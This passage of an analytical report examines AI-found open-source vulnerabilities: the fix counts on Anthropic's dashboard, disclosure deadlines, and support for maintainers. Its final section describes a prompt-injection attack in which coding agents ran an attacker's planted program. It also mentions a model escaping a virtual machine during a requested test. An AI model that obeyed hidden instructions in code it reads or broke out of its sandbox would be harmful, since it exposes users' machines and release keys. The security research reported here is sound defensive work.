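Garrity was much harsher in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". He also wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since his September review. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply when the article came out.

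The number 217 comes from the dashboard's *ledger*, a list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company hasn't altered them. Until then, readers can't see which project has the flaw. On 2 November the ledger's 7,349 entries were divided as follows:

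| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's numbers against the dashboard and found that the 217 are among the 629 patched flaws. The other 412 don't have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary doesn't define that status, but the ledger most likely marks a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic publishes it, which can be long after the patch. The OpenSC overflow became public on 17 August, 141 days after its patch. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days earlier are still not public.

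If so, outsiders can inspect 217 fixes, but Anthropic knows of 629, which is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Garrity's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. He has found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published this year.

The choice of number matters most for Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled. Between late August and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and took it as a sign that Anthropic was not checking its data carefully. That may be fair, but it is also a reason not to assume the lower number is correct. He also divides by all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse because Anthropic had never told maintainers about most of them.

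Garrity also seems to have misread the duplicates. He wrote that he had warned about this in September, when he predicted that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. Flaws that somebody else had already reported would be among the 419 withdrawn. He had better evidence for his warning in September, when he counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

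Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck ends its review with an advertisement for its own products. He thinks this explains the review's sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong. He agrees with Garrity that the burden falls on maintainers, and the duplicates support that view more strongly than either of them noticed.

### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic's most favourable number is its "true positive rate". By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, only 17% of the total, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. The 94.2% includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers may never fix. Garrity doubts the rate because it rose while Anthropic was withdrawing findings and marking duplicates.

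The rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November is poor evidence that Claude's findings became more accurate. EconoTimes reports that by August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576. By November they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number confirmed had risen by 1,433. The new reviews alone can't account for that increase, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or dropped some invalid findings from the count. The dashboard's list of changes doesn't show which.

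Garrity also cites curl, whose maintainers had at that point confirmed six of 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner as vulnerabilities and decided that 19 were not. Stenberg's final count was five accepted out of 45. These reports arrived three days after the dashboard's last update and no outside firm had reviewed them, so they don't directly test the 94.2% figure. They show how much such figures depend on what is counted, since most of the reports that curl decided were not vulnerabilities still described ordinary bugs.

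Severity ratings have the same problem. In September, Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In the dashboard's own comparison, Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating 88% of the time, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

That comparison also leaves out candidates that never reached the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones when it decides what to report. In May, it published broader results for the 1,752 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical and reviewers had assessed by then. The reviewers found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity.

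Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 14% of the reported flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical (75 of 530) and 2% of the rest (22 of 1,066). Severity may not be the only reason, because the serious reports were probably also easier to act on. Reviewers had checked about two-thirds of the serious reports before Anthropic sent them, but only about a tenth of the others.

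Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched. With 455 of the 530 still unpatched, the final average will be much longer.

### The 500 flaws from February

Readers can't tell from these numbers what happened to the 500 flaws that Anthropic announced in February. The dashboard covers findings by several Claude models from 1 November 2025 onwards, so it may include some of the 500. But Anthropic doesn't list them as a group, and unpublished ledger entries don't identify the project.

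Even the three flaws that Anthropic described in detail are hard to find in the dashboard's list of public CVE records. The list has no entry for Ghostscript or CGIF, and its only OpenSC entry is the overflow from March. Anthropic credits that discovery to Mythos Preview, not to Opus 4.6, the model behind the February research.

Maintainers had patched only 97 flaws in total by 22 May, so if the dashboard does include all 500, fewer than a fifth of them had been fixed. If Anthropic handled the 500 separately, the dashboard doesn't show how many were fixed. Nobody outside the company can yet give a better number than Guy Azari's February count of two or three visible fixes.

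### Where more of the findings get fixed

The dashboard also leaves out customers who scan their own code, which is what Anthropic built Claude Code Security for. According to the May update, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the product in the three weeks after it became Claude Security, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It did not say how many vulnerabilities those customers had found, so the share they patched can't be compared with the open-source share. Customers had found a million vulnerabilities by October, but that figure doesn't show how many were fixed.

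Mozilla is the best-known case of a team that kept up with the findings. Its 271 fixes in Firefox 150 were more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic. By contrast, the 629 patches on the dashboard average less than one per project that received a report. Mozilla had paid engineers and its own access to the model, so it didn't have to wait for outside reports. The 271 fixes don't include findings that Mozilla rejected or left for later.

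Microsoft is also patching more flaws. In May it expected its monthly patches to "continue trending larger for some time". In October, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, from Krebs on Security, reported that the company had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credited language models for the volume. A large company can evidently raise its capacity to fix flaws a lot within months. We can't tell from the total how many known flaws Microsoft still had to fix.

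Money and ownership may not be the only reasons findings go unfixed. Cornelißen runs a small project, KIberschutz, that also uses AI to look for flaws in other people's open-source code. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It averages eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half. Cornelißen attributes the higher fix rate to his team verifying every finding and sending evidence that maintainers can reproduce. He is judging his own work, the sample is tiny, and he doesn't say how old the reports are or how he chose the projects. Still, 80% is so far above Anthropic's 12% that this checking probably accounts for some of the gap.

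### What would settle the question

The most useful addition would be the share of reports that maintainers had fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days, grouped by the month in which Anthropic sent them. Growth in the number of reports would then not distort the result. If 60% of the March reports had a fix after 180 days and the September reports were being fixed at the same rate, maintainers would be coping with the extra volume. If a much smaller share of the September reports had been fixed at the same age, Ashley would be right about open source. Anthropic already records most of these dates and could publish the totals without naming any project.

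Anthropic would need to divide those groups by the maintainers' own severity rating and by whether an outside firm had reviewed the report. A low fix rate among minor, unreviewed reports would matter much less than the same rate among serious, confirmed ones. Anthropic would also have to separate the reports that maintainers rejected from those they hadn't got to, since a rejected report will never have a patch.

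Nobody has published how quickly these 680 projects fixed flaws found without AI in earlier years, so it is hard to judge whether 12% is unusually low. To show how often Claude Security's findings become fixes, Anthropic would need to publish how many of them customers confirmed, fixed and dismissed. It is hardest to measure how many users install the fixes, because open-source maintainers usually can't see who runs their software or which version they have.

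## How long a reported flaw should stay private

By November, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and outsiders usually couldn't tell which projects were affected. Secrecy protects users as long as no attacker finds the flaw independently. But users who don't know about a flaw can't defend themselves against it, and a busy maintainer may put off a fix that nobody is waiting for. Finders therefore usually set a *disclosure deadline*, a date on which they will publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists.

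The deadline is mostly a threat to get the maintainer to release a fix in time. The finder would much prefer that to either publishing an unfixed flaw or waiting longer. Publishing informs attackers and users at the same moment, and although some users can switch off the affected feature or block access to it, many will do nothing. Waiting past the deadline keeps the flaw secret a little longer, but maintainers learn that the date doesn't mean much.

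### Where the 90 days came from

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and its competitors, did much to make 90 days the usual deadline. Early on, it published flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products after the companies missed the deadline. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team then added a 14-day grace period for companies that had already scheduled a patch.

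The threat seems to have worked. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws from the years after that change. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, so the team published only 60, or 3%, without a patch. But many of those vendors were large companies with paid security staff, and they had far fewer reports to handle. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

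### Volume and rediscovery

In February, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic warned that 90-day disclosure windows "may not hold up against the speed and volume" of the flaws that language models find. Ashley predicted that they would not. Josh Bressers pointed out in *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* that many organisations already needed more than 90 days.

None of them said whether the new period should be longer or shorter, and there are good arguments for both.

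The volume of reports is a reason to allow more time. If 15 reports arrive on one day, the volunteer who can fix five flaws a month can fix them all in 90 days, but a 30-day deadline would make ten of them public before they were fixed. A longer deadline only helps with a single batch, though. If 20 reports arrive every month, the volunteer will miss a 90-day deadline on those that arrive after the first month. Doubling the deadline to 180 days delays this by only a month.

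The risk that someone else will find a reported flaw is a reason to keep it private for less time. Before language models, Lillian Ablon estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of a private stock of zero-days each year. Suppose a maintainer takes 80 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day deadline but could do it in 25 under pressure. At Ablon's rate, the faster fix lowers the chance that somebody else finds the flaw first from 1.3% to 0.4%, which hardly justifies disrupting anyone's work. If the rate were 10% a month (an invented figure), the chance would fall from 24% to 8%.

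All of that benefit comes from the faster fix. If the maintainer still needs 80 days, a 30-day deadline reveals the flaw to every attacker 50 days before it is fixed. If the flaw had stayed private, there was only about a one-in-four chance that anyone else would find it. The case for a shorter deadline depends heavily on whether maintainers can speed up. A large company can move engineers from other work, but Bressers evidently thinks many organisations can't.

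Publishing a flaw has a clearer benefit when attackers already know about it, because publication alerts users that they need to act and gives attackers little new information. This is why Anthropic and Google both have a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are exploiting.

### Anthropic's new deadlines

On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for reports it sends from 1 January 2027. It no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because once one model is able to find a bug, there is a growing chance that a different model will find it too. It says it is seeing more of this rediscovery but gives no figure. It also argues that models can now help write fixes.

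| Rule | Reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for everything else | 90 days | 45 days |
| Extension for a maintainer who is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Deadline for a flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
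| Usual wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

The coordinator is a third party that helps a finder reach a maintainer. A maintainer has to ask for the 14-day extension, and Anthropic may refuse it. Anthropic may allow a further seven days for a flaw that is under attack.

Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, gives maintainers more flexibility. Anthropic will generally accept a maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gets 45 days. That could affect many reports, since Claude has tended to rate flaws as much more severe than maintainers do. Anthropic also says it will agree on a timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose fix requires a change to an internet standard.

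Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends them many findings at once. For an overloaded project, this may matter more than the deadline. A volunteer who can handle five reports a month, with 30 days for each, can't handle 15 on the same day. However, the deadline period starts only when Anthropic sends the report. If a flaw waits six months in Anthropic's queue, an attacker can find it before the maintainer knows it exists.

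The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. This is a large exception, because most of Anthropic's reports so far have been unreviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to unreviewed findings.

Anthropic has not always enforced the old deadline either. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that it had not published after 90 days, with 168 more due to reach that point within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers with overdue serious flaws another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports on its dashboard, in line with the policy that starts on 1 January. Zorz observes that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Maintainers who saw the old deadline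 pass without consequences have some reason to doubt the new one, at least until Anthropic starts publishing the reports.

Garrity also found the old policy contradictory. Anthropic said it aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but also that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The new policy repeats both statements with shorter periods. The most likely reading seems to be that Anthropic will publish a short notice with the patch and the full details a month later, which would make the two statements compatible.

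### A critical flaw reported on 4 January

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027 and nobody replies. It turns to a coordinator on 19 January and publishes the flaw on 3 February. Under the old policy, it would have turned to the coordinator on 3 February and published on 4 April. The new policy gives the coordinator 15 days to find somebody who can fix the flaw, down from 60.

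That may be enough for a maintainer who missed an email, but not for one who has stopped work for a month. If Anthropic had reported a serious flaw to curl under the new rules on 1 July, when curl's summer break from reports began, the deadline would have been 31 July, three days before curl began accepting reports again. Somebody at curl would probably have made an exception, but a smaller project might have had nobody to ask.

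Now suppose the maintainer confirms the flaw on 6 January but needs longer to test the fix on older versions. Shortly before 3 February, they ask for an extension, and Anthropic gives them until 17 February. They release the patch on 15 February. Anthropic can then announce the flaw, but it would usually hold back the full technical details until 17 March to give downstream users time to install the patch. Under the old policy, the maintainer would not have needed an extension, and the full details would have come out on 1 April.

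If the patch were not ready by 17 February, Anthropic would normally publish anyway. It reserves the right to move deadlines for exceptionally complex fixes, but it probably wouldn't do so just because a volunteer was short of time.

### What Google and OpenAI do

Project Zero announced shorter disclosure deadlines three days before Anthropic did. Under the new policy, which Silvanovich calls "Full X", the team publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Shepherd (2026) points out in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the deadlines cover open-source maintainers as well as companies.

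In 2020, Project Zero published the details of a flaw after 90 days regardless of when the fix came, according to Security Magazine. From 2021, it gave users time to update before publishing if the vendor had released a fix within 90 days. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. The team has now dropped both this extra time and the grace period.

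The table shows the day the full details of the critical flaw from 4 January would normally become public under each policy. This assumes every policy was already in effect.

| Policy | No reply and no patch | Patch on 15 February |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, old | 4 April | 1 April |
| Anthropic, new | 3 February | 17 March |
| Project Zero, 90 days | 4 April | 4 April |
| Project Zero, 60 days | 5 March | 5 March |
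| Project Zero, 30 days | 3 February | 3 February |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | No fixed date |

From 2028, a maintainer who needs six weeks would see Project Zero publish the flaw 12 days before the patch. Anthropic's extension avoids this.

Google and Anthropic also disagree about withholding a flaw's details after it has been patched. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so holding back the details creates "a false sense of secrecy". If so, Anthropic's 30-day wait does little to protect users who update slowly, though it may still hinder less capable attackers.

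Project Zero ignores severity as well, because a flaw's severity doesn't change the chance that an attacker will find it. But severity does change the harm, and a volunteer with 15 reports needs to know which to fix first. Ignoring severity suits Project Zero better than it would suit Anthropic, because Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may reasonably treat low-quality reports differently.

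Before settling on the new dates, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They mainly worried that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that engineers would fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more severe flaws from other sources, and that vendors with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by spreading the change over more than a year. Anthropic is going from 90 days to 30 in one step, with about six weeks' notice. Many of the people it reports to are volunteers, and the vendors' objections seem at least as strong for them.

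OpenAI has no fixed deadline for disclosure. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maintainer can't be reached or isn't dealing with the report diligently. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI left the deadline open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. This is close to the argument from volume, and OpenAI made it in June 2025, before rediscovery had become so common.

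A case from autumn 2026 supports arguments for both longer and shorter deadlines. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the company spent two months leading a response to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections for their customers. A strict 30-day deadline might well have exposed those websites before the work was complete. But another security firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws, so an attacker could have found them too and kept them secret.

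Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should be. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that can help write patches, so both could gain if maintainers have to work faster.

### Who may know before the public

A finder can also tell a limited group first. In the process OpenAI proposed after the PHP case, the maintainers and a few researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then tell organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies. Next they tell governments and a wider group of operators. The public learns of the flaw when the patch comes out. Maintainers decide whom to tell and when, and they can revise the schedule if the flaw leaks.

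Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, telling ten of them would create about a 10% risk of a leak, and telling 50 about a 40% risk. Even a partial leak can be enough to expose the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes it harder to keep the flaw secret until an agreed date.

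In July 2025, Project Zero began to test a compromise. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor and the product and give the date of the deadline, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). Downstream organisations can then prepare for an update, but anyone with a capable model also learns which product to search and that it contains a serious flaw.

Project Glasswing was much stricter at first and required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that Anthropic said the partners had pushed for this because they were worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers.

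In May 2026 Anthropic let partners share findings, tools and code with outsiders and say publicly that they belong to the programme. The news came out the same day that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic had started sending partners the new terms the week before, so his letter probably didn't cause the change, but he was one of several people pressing for it. A spokesperson said the company had adapted the rules as the programme matured (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

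According to Quartz, community and regional banks without access to the model were already receiving some of its findings when the rules changed, but the new terms let partners decide whether to share. A company that finds a serious flaw in its own product through Glasswing can still keep it private while it works on a fix, whereas a volunteer who receives a reviewed report of a similar flaw from Anthropic in January will normally have 30 days.

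## Whether free tools and shared help give maintainers enough capacity

A volunteer who has 30 days to fix a serious flaw needs time or expert help. During 2026, AI companies and their partners offered maintainers free subscriptions, money, and engineers who check findings and write patches. Subscriptions are the easiest to give away, but they leave most of the work to the maintainer.

### What free access gives a project

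In February Anthropic invited maintainers to apply for free access to Claude Code Security without saying who would qualify, how long the access would last or how many people it would accept. A week later it made a broader offer, Claude for Open Source. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) lists the terms as six months of Claude Max 20x, a subscription that normally costs $200 a month, for up to 10,000 people. Applicants had to help lead a project with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark) or a million downloads a month from npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. People with less visible but widely used software could also apply. If all 10,000 places were filled, the offer would be worth $12 million at list price.

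Stars measure popularity, and a small library can be part of thousands of products without attracting many stars. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship*, are better at including such libraries. A maintainer now qualifies if at least 500 other repositories or 100 packages depend on the project, or if it is downloaded at least 200,000 times a month. Maintainers who qualify now get Claude Ultra free, still for six months. After that, the account returns to the free plan or to whatever the maintainer was paying for before. Dataconomy reported that applications would close on 30 June, but Anthropic was still taking them in November.

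Anthropic has not published how many maintainers or projects have joined. Its April report on the Claude Code Security preview gave no separate figure for open source. The Claude Security plugin has 8,580 installs by Anthropic's count, but any Claude Code user can install it, so we can't tell how many of those installs are by open-source maintainers.

The free subscription doesn't include the hosted version of Claude Security. In April Anthropic said Team and Max customers would get it soon, which would have included maintainers on the free Max plan, but by December those customers still didn't have it. Maintainers can use the plugin instead, though without a Mythos model. Anthropic warns that scanning a whole codebase can use a lot of the user's allowance. Scanning each proposed change automatically on GitHub requires API access, which the subscription doesn't cover.

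Anthropic was more generous to companies than to maintainers. Its launch offer, which began in October, gave eligible Enterprise customers up to $25,000 of free scanning a month for two months, while six months of Claude Max would have cost a maintainer $1,200.

OpenAI copied the offer in March. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave core maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, which also cost $200 a month, and "conditional access" to its own security scanner. OpenAI did not publish exact thresholds.

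### What the tool leaves to the maintainer

The plugin lists problems and drafts patches for them. A separate AI agent then checks that each patch fixes the one finding, adds no new vulnerability and otherwise leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. If the agent can't confirm all three, the maintainer gets a note with the reason instead of a patch.

The maintainer still has to decide whether the finding matters, test the change, merge it, release it and deal with users whose software it breaks. Many projects support several older versions, so someone may also have to copy the fix into each of them (*backporting*). Bressers describes missing backports as a new kind of security problem that "nobody really knows how to solve".

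A free subscription also doesn't help a project whose maintainer has disappeared. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the security company runZero published seven flaws in FatFs in the summer. FatFs is a library for reading and writing files that manufacturers build into cameras, drones, industrial controllers and cryptocurrency hardware wallets. The maintainer did not respond, so there was no official fix, and every manufacturer had to write its own.

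### Credits and cash

Money can pay for some of this work, but most of what the AI companies announced was credit for using their own models.

| Funder | Amount | Form | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (March) | $12.5 million | Grants | Helping maintainers triage and fix reports |
| Anthropic (April) | $4 million | Donations | Open-source security organisations |
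| Anthropic (April) | Up to $100 million | Credits for Mythos Preview | Participants in Project Glasswing |
| Anthropic (August) | $35 million | Credits for Claude | Organisations that help maintainers |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access | Maintainers and others with limited security resources |

The cash totals at most $16.5 million, compared with up to $135 million in credits from Anthropic alone. Maintainers can use credits to have a model draft a patch, but not to pay a volunteer to test it. If the Linux Foundation divided the grants it announced in March equally among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, each project would get about $18,000.

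Money alone may not be enough either. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Mark Ryland of Amazon's cloud business said that projects also needed "the right tools and expertise" to handle AI-generated reports. His company sells such tools, but his point is reasonable. A grant doesn't always free up time for a volunteer with a full-time job, and few people know an old codebase well enough to step in.

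The August credits, which Anthropic calls the Defender Advantage Fund, go to organisations instead of individual maintainers. They are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. Giving the credits to organisations could work well if they have staff who can review the model's output. Anthropic began with a small number of large pilot grants. OpenAI's commitment is much larger, but The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* notes that the company has published no detailed criteria for choosing among independent projects.

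In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Cooper Quintin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used October's PHP emergency to argue for more funding. Quintin says PHP runs nearly 70% of websites.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) calls the March grants "a genuine start" but argues that finding and reporting flaws will probably fail if funders ignore the condition of the projects. Attackers also take over maintainers' accounts and publish malicious versions of their software, which scanning for coding mistakes does not prevent. The think tank wants more support for existing programmes such as GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which ties its payments to security improvements. In GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, the UAParser.js project credits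 that fund with helping it secure its workflows and plan for incidents.

### Engineers who check and patch

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, announced on 22 June, gives maintainers some expert time as well as six months of ChatGPT Pro. An engineer from Trail of Bits, which also checks some of Anthropic's findings, first asks the maintainers what help they want. The engineer then spends a week on the code with OpenAI's models, reproduces each finding, removes duplicates, corrects the severity rating and writes patches. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. The first participants included curl, Python, the Go programming language and Sigstore, which developers use to sign software.

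OpenAI said its models needed this supervision because, although they are very good at finding flaws, they also produce many false positives that would add to maintainers' backlogs.

According to its running count, Trail of Bits has reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Of these, 679 have a patch, and projects have merged 472 of the patches, or about 70%. That is a good acceptance rate, since the other 207 are still open and maintainers may yet merge them. But the remaining 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, have no patch, even though the programme exists to provide patches.

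Those figures work out at about 28 issues per codebase, nine of them with patches. The volunteer who has 40 hours a month, and needs six hours to check a report and two to fix the flaw, would take 224 hours to deal with 28 reports without help, which is more than five months' work. If Trail of Bits does the checking and a finished patch takes an hour to review, the volunteer needs nine hours for the patches and 38 for the other 19 flaws. That cuts the average time per flaw from eight hours to less than two, but the total is still more than a month's work, and other people's reports keep arriving.

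The maintainers Trail of Bits quotes are enthusiastic. One said the findings "were all correct" and came with patches that needed only minor changes. Another said they had received nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in reports better than any others that year. Trail of Bits chose these comments, so they don't show how typical the experience was. Even so, some of the maintainers mention the work left to do. One praised the findings and added, "It will take us a while to get through them all," and another now had "hundreds of actionable bug reports".

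curl's case also suggests that this kind of help has limits. OpenAI named it as a participant on 22 June, and nine days later curl began its month-long break from reports. Patch the Planet probably didn't cause that, since curl was getting reports from everywhere, but it didn't prevent it either.

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried a similar approach on a smaller scale. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, an average of 16 or 17 per project instead of hundreds. Both companies sell AI programming tools, so they too have an interest in showing that AI findings can help maintainers.

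### Akrites

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, JPMorganChase and Red Hat. Akrites is a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, with a single process for disclosing flaws. Large companies have their own teams to receive reports, organise fixes and warn customers, but most open-source projects don't. According to *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026), maintainers get one channel for serious flaws instead of several overlapping ones.

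A shared team could spare maintainers many duplicate reports by merging them first, provided that finders send their reports through it. The founders include the AI companies that find many of the flaws, which is promising. But independent researchers and people with free subscriptions can still write to maintainers directly.

The Akrites founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, also treats patching as the bottleneck. Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months. He wants "one trusted fix" to reach everyone who depends on the code. Many downstream companies write their own patches or wait, so a shared fix would save effort even where it gives the maintainer no extra time.

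Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that also manages some of the March grants, provided the first money for Akrites. Converge Digest reports that Akrites invited other organisations to contribute engineers or funds. Ericsson promised both. Engineers are probably more useful, for the same reason that Patch the Planet helps more than a subscription. Akrites was due to start accepting reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*), so it has had at most three months to produce results.

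### Relying on a free offer

Projects that accept this help may come to depend on it. In April an LWN reader asked when the AI companies would stop scanning open-source code for free. Another reader expected them to continue more or less indefinitely, but only for a limited set of projects, which he thought would be ones the companies used themselves. His reasons were that the scans are good publicity and that the companies can discuss the results openly, which they can't do with a customer's private code. He also expected today's best models to become a commodity within a year or two, so that projects could run their own.

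If he is right, the popular projects face little risk, and the neglected ones won't get much help from these companies anyway. The Atlantic Council is more worried about the companies' motives, and asks them not to turn open source into a testing ground for their models or use the flaws they find as "leverage to win enterprise contracts". Anthropic describes its subscriptions as a thank-you to contributors. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the companies could be doing useful work partly for the publicity.

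The risk depends on how a project uses the offer. A maintainer who uses six free months to fix old flaws keeps those fixes after the subscription ends. A project that comes to rely on AI review of every change would then have to pay, find another provider or go back to checking by hand. Competing offers and open-weight models make this less serious than it would be with a single supplier. An engineer who leaves after a week is harder to replace, though Trail of Bits also leaves tests and tools that the project can keep using.

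### Hidden instructions in the code

Using an AI scanner also creates a security risk. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Somebody can therefore hide instructions in that material, an attack called *prompt injection*. Scanners are an obvious target because they read code, often written by strangers.

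Peter Dohr of CSIS raised this concern about Claude Code Security soon after its launch. He wrote that such attacks on AI programming assistants often succeeded and that many defences stopped fewer than half of the sophisticated ones. He thought the danger was greatest with code from untrusted sources.

In July the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, demonstrated the attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov added misleading material and a program of their own to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up places. When they asked each agent to test the library's security, the agents ran the planted program, which a real attacker could have used to take control of the user's machine.

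Both tools were in a mode where a separate AI system approves commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to the user. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 detected something wrong with the added files but still ran the program. Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack many times but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often it would fail.

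The researchers did not test Claude Security. The hosted version presumably runs on Anthropic's servers, so a hijacked scan there would not directly endanger the customer's computer. The plugin is much closer to what they tested, because it runs inside Claude Code on the user's machine and Anthropic recommends the same automatic mode for it. The version that maintainers can get with a free subscription is therefore the more exposed one. A maintainer's machine may also hold the keys for publishing releases, so an attacker who took it over could reach everyone who depends on the project.

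Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside their disclosure policies, and say they received no reply. Other researchers presented related flaws in coding agents at the Black Hat conference in August. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all three companies released protections against those flaws, but that organisations with similar default settings might still be at risk.

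The AI Now researchers don't think better models will solve the problem. They advise against letting an agent read untrusted material if it can also run commands or reach sensitive systems. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of what makes these scanners useful. A maintainer could instead run the scan on a separate machine that holds no passwords or release keys. That removes most of the danger, but a model can escape even a virtual machine. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so three times when Trail of Bits asked it to try.

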